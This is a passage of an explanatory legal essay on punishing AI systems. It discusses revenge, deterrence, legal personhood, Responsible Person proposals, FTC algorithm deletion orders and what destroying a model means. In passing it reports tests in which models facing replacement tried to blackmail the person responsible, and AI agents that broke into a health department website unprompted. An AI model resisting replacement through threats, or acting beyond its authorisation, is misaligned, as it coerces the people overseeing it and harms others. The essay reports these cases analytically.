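In *Revenge against Robots*, Mulligan (2018) imagines a country where a generous public fund quickly pays anyone injured by a car. A driver hits a pedestrian, the fund pays, and the driver never thinks about it again. The pedestrian has lost no money but may still feel frustrated. Mulligan says the pedestrian lacks satisfaction, by which she means regaining the standing that the injury took away.

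Suppose a gardening robot that learns from experience starts breaking windows instead of pruning bushes. No other robot of its kind does this, and its programmers cannot explain why it does. Mulligan argues that the robot is then the true cause of the damage, as a dog is when it bites a postman. The law can make the manufacturer pay, but it cannot stop the victim from being angry with the robot. She sees no reason not to punish the robot if that would help the victim, because the robot will feel neither pain nor shame.

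Mulligan's evidence supports a milder conclusion. She cites one study in which revenge satisfied people when the offender understood why he was suffering, and another in which revenge made people dwell on the wrong for longer. Since a robot may not be able to show that it understands, she wants an authority to recognise the wrong publicly. A court could do that in a judgment against the manufacturer, without punishing the robot. She also accepts that people may blame the developer when many similar devices make the same mistake. Copies of a chatbot's model usually share its faults, so her argument is less relevant to chatbots. Most participants in the surveys on punishing machines had not been harmed by one, so we cannot tell from the results whether punishing a machine would help a victim.

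Mulligan also worries about innocent owners. Destroying a robot that is expensive or hard to replace could cost its owner far more than the damage the robot did. She compares this with civil forfeiture, which critics fault for taking property from people who did nothing wrong.

Wilson agrees that the wish to punish nonhuman things keeps returning, but thinks the law should restrain it. One of his examples is a trial from the 890s, in which Pope Stephen VI had the corpse of an earlier pope, Formosus, dressed in robes and seated before a council, with a deacon to speak for it. The council convicted Formosus, had the fingers he had used for blessings cut off, and had his body thrown into the Tiber. A corpse cannot suffer, reform or pay, so the trial could only have benefited the living, in this case Formosus's political enemies. Wilson's modern example, a hitchhiking robot that somebody beheaded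 in Philadelphia in 2015, is less useful. The robot had hurt nobody, so the beheading looks like vandalism rather than retribution.

### Can an AI system be deterred, suffer or pay?

Abbott and Sarch focus on what they call Hard AI Crime, in which a machine does something that would be criminal if a person did it, but no human is to blame. In their example, a program that buys course materials for Harvard students learns from the students' online discussions to order radioactive material. Students die, although everyone who built and used the program took reasonable care.

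| Who or what the court punishes | Would the threat deter it? | Can it suffer? | Can it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Often | Yes | Sometimes |
| A corporation | Yes, through its managers and owners | No, but people in it can | Usually |
| A pig | No | Yes | No, but its owner loses its value |
| A present-day AI system | Doubtful | Disputed | No |

Abbott and Sarch accept that punishing one program would probably not deter other programs. They argue that the punishment could deter people, because developers and owners would lose a valuable system and others would take more care to avoid the same loss. That is true, but a fine on the company would have the same effect without putting the program on trial.

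Since they wrote, it has become less certain that AI systems would ignore such threats, but this does little to strengthen the case for punishment. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, models that learned they were about to be replaced sometimes tried to blackmail the person responsible. The scenarios were artificial, but the results suggest that a threat of deletion might teach a capable system to avoid being caught. Developers can also change a system's behaviour directly by retraining it.

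The question about suffering matters because the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined punishment as involving pain or something else "normally considered unpleasant". Abbott and Sarch point out that the word "normally" allows exceptions. Prison was still a punishment for the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik, even though he wanted to go there. They also consider the philosopher Philippa Foot's view that things can be good or bad for a plant, which feels nothing, because of what it needs to live and reproduce. A program might have interests in this limited sense. But the philosopher Joel Feinberg had argued earlier that real interests require desires and some awareness.

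Feinberg's view better describes people who want a killer to suffer. Switching off a program that feels nothing does not give them that. If an AI system could suffer, Mulligan's reason for not sparing it would no longer apply, and a court would need to be much surer that it deserved to suffer. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a court could convict an AI system without punishing it, which might give victims some public recognition, but they acknowledge that this could also encourage people to think of the system as a responsible member of society.

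An AI system can pay only if somebody gives it money, so a company could limit what victims collect by making the system a separate legal person and giving it very little. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that companies would use artificial persons as shields in this way.

Making an AI system a legal person could shield the people behind it from liability, as has happened with other artificial persons. When the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that supported the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, its creditors sued the member governments. The House of Lords held that the governments did not owe the Council's debts. Compulsory insurance would reduce this danger for victims of AI, but it would protect them whether or not the system was a legal person.

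### A human who answers for the system

Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is possible in principle but that its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Legislators would have to decide what counts as intent in a machine, and what counts as the voluntary act that criminal law requires. They would also have to make AI a legal person. They could give it only duties at first, but Abbott and Sarch fear that rights would follow, as they did for American corporations, which won broad protection for political spending in 2010.

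Abbott and Sarch would instead give every AI system a *Responsible Person*. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems, it would be the owner, failing that the developer, and failing that the user. New laws would set out how the Responsible Person must supervise the system and make it a crime to breach those duties carelessly or recklessly. Britain's authorised self-driving entity is a similar idea. If the Responsible Person is an individual at a company, they want it to be an executive, so that the company cannot nominate a junior employee to take the blame. The crash in Tempe shows why this matters, since prosecutors charged only the operator.

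The proposal does not fully handle the cases it was meant for. In the Harvard example, everyone took reasonable care, so a Responsible Person who had done his duty would be innocent. The law could convict him anyway, but Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about punishing people who are not at fault. It is probably better to punish nobody in such a case and compensate the families through strict civil liability or a fund. Abbott and Sarch mention the American fund for vaccine injuries, which is financed by a tax on vaccines.

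How much this gap matters depends on how often such cases happen. In 2019, Abbott and Sarch knew of no high-profile example. The recent break-ins by AI agents come closer to being one, because a person who deliberately broke into a health department's website would normally be committing a crime, and there is no public evidence that anyone told the agent to do it. But investigators would first have to ask whether the company had tested and contained its agents properly.

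Another option is to prosecute the company. *Forms of Robot Liability* argues that punishing robots is currently neither coherent nor practical, but that corporate criminal responsibility could cover harm by robots that a corporation controls and that operate for its benefit. Prosecutors would not have to find one guilty employee. But a rich company may treat a fine as a business expense, so the penalty would have to be large or restrict what the company may do.

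### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots. One was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The proposal concerned compensation, not criminal trials, but more than 150 experts still signed an open letter calling legal personality for robots "inappropriate whatever the legal status model".

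The European Commission never proposed electronic personhood. In 2020 Parliament itself stated that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience, and the EU later extended product liability to software instead. Victims can therefore sue a company, which is most of what electronic personhood was meant to provide.

The debate now concerns future AI systems that might deserve rights of their own. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of legal person. The law creates "fictional" persons, such as corporations, to organise relations between people, and can dissolve them, but it recognises human beings as persons because of what they already are. The United Nations calls this recognition *legal identity*. It usually begins when a birth is registered, and it brings basic rights such as due process. When a country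 grants personhood to a river, Alexander and colleagues explain, the legal person is strictly an organisation with duties towards the river, not the river itself.

Alexander and colleagues report that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has settled the question. They think this may work for today's disputes but could produce contradictions if future systems become more independent and humanlike. For example, people might want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, which they can't do with an object. Alexander and colleagues would consider personhood only for systems that are advanced enough and can be told apart as individuals.

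This distinction creates a problem for proposals to punish AI. Fictional personhood would let a victim sue an AI system, but it would not make the system deserve to suffer. Legal identity might make punishment meaningful, but a system that had it would presumably also have a right to life, so a court could not delete it just to reassure the public.

Some legislators want to rule out legal personhood for AI now. Utah passed a law in 2024 that bars its government bodies from granting it, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that he also opposes the idea, because giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. His objection is strongest against laws that would make the AI system liable instead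 of the company. It is weaker against a law that made both liable, although the company's lawyers could still blame the AI system.

### Orders to delete and withdraw models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has come closest to punishing an algorithm. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to delete data it had deceptively collected from Facebook users and any algorithms built from that data. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from data its weight-loss app had collected from children without proper parental consent.

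Wilson regards this remedy, known as *algorithmic disgorgement*, as fairly close to punishing AI. But in these cases the FTC objected to how the companies had obtained the data, so any blame fell on them, and nobody accused the algorithms of hurting anyone. The main effect was to take away something the companies had gained by breaking the law, like making a fraudster give up his profits.

The FTC's 2023 case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, was more about preventing harm. The company's facial recognition system had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters, and employees followed some of them around the shops. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using such systems for security for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and the algorithms developed from them, which made sense whether or not anyone thought the system guilty.

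Disgorgement would be much harsher for a large language model. Suppose a company spends $1 billion training a model and a court finds that it obtained 1% of the data illegally. Deleting the model would destroy that investment, most of which had nothing to do with the offence. The court could instead order the company to remove the data and retrain, or to pay the data's value.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the wider arrangement as a licensing system in practice. The withdrawal resembles California's suspension of Cruise's permits much more than the hanging of a pig. It interrupted access to the models, and presumably some of Anthropic's income,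 for nineteen days, but it did not depend on convicting either model of anything, and neither was destroyed.

In lawsuits over deaths and injuries, families have mostly asked for money and safeguards. The Raines want OpenAI to check users' ages and automatically end conversations about self-harm. In December 2024, two Texas families whose children had survived asked a court to take Character.AI offline until its makers fixed the dangers. Florida also wants OpenAI to stop developing its models until outside guardrails are in place. Lifting a restriction once the danger is fixed makes sense if the aim is to remove a hazard, but it would be strange in a punishment, since convicted murderers are not released as soon as they stop being dangerous.

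All these orders are addressed to people or companies. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) gives one reason. Courts normally enforce an order by threatening to punish anyone who disobeys, and ordering a robot to stop doing something is often complicated. Someone has to turn the order into code, and that person or company can be held to account if the robot carries on.

### What it means to destroy a model

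The hangman at Savigny could be sure that the sow was dead, but an order to destroy an AI model could mean several things, because a model is a set of files.

| What the order removes | What may remain |
|---|---|
| The copy that did the harm | Every other running copy |
| Public access | The stored model, which the company can still use |
| The company's stored copies | Downloaded copies, and the data and methods for training it again |
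| The data and everything trained on it | Copies held by strangers, and what the engineers learned |

Deleting the copy that did the harm would prevent almost no further harm if the other copies have the same fault. Withdrawing a model from public use protects the public for as long as the withdrawal lasts, and a company can do this without deleting the model. In February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model at issue in *Raine*, from ChatGPT. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the models it had publicly released for as long as the company exists, partly because it was unsure whether models have interests that matter.

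A court could have every copy of a model destroyed if the model had never left one company's computers and the order covered backups, copies held by suppliers and versions adapted for particular customers. The court would also have to decide whether to include smaller models that the company had trained on the original's answers. If thousands of people had downloaded the model, a deletion order would punish the developer but leave the model in use.

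Deleting a model can also destroy evidence. A victim's family may need to run the same version to show that it gives dangerous advice, and later victims may need it too. A court that orders deletion should therefore keep a sealed copy until related cases are over, even if relatives are upset that the model still exists.

The cost of deleting a model would depend on how quickly the company could replace it. If the model earns $100 million a month and its successor is ready in two weeks, the company loses about $50 million in sales. If the successor takes a year, the company loses $1.2 billion. Neither figure depends on how many people the model harmed, and the Attorney General made the same complaint about deodands. A court that wants the penalty to reflect the harm would do better to fine the company.
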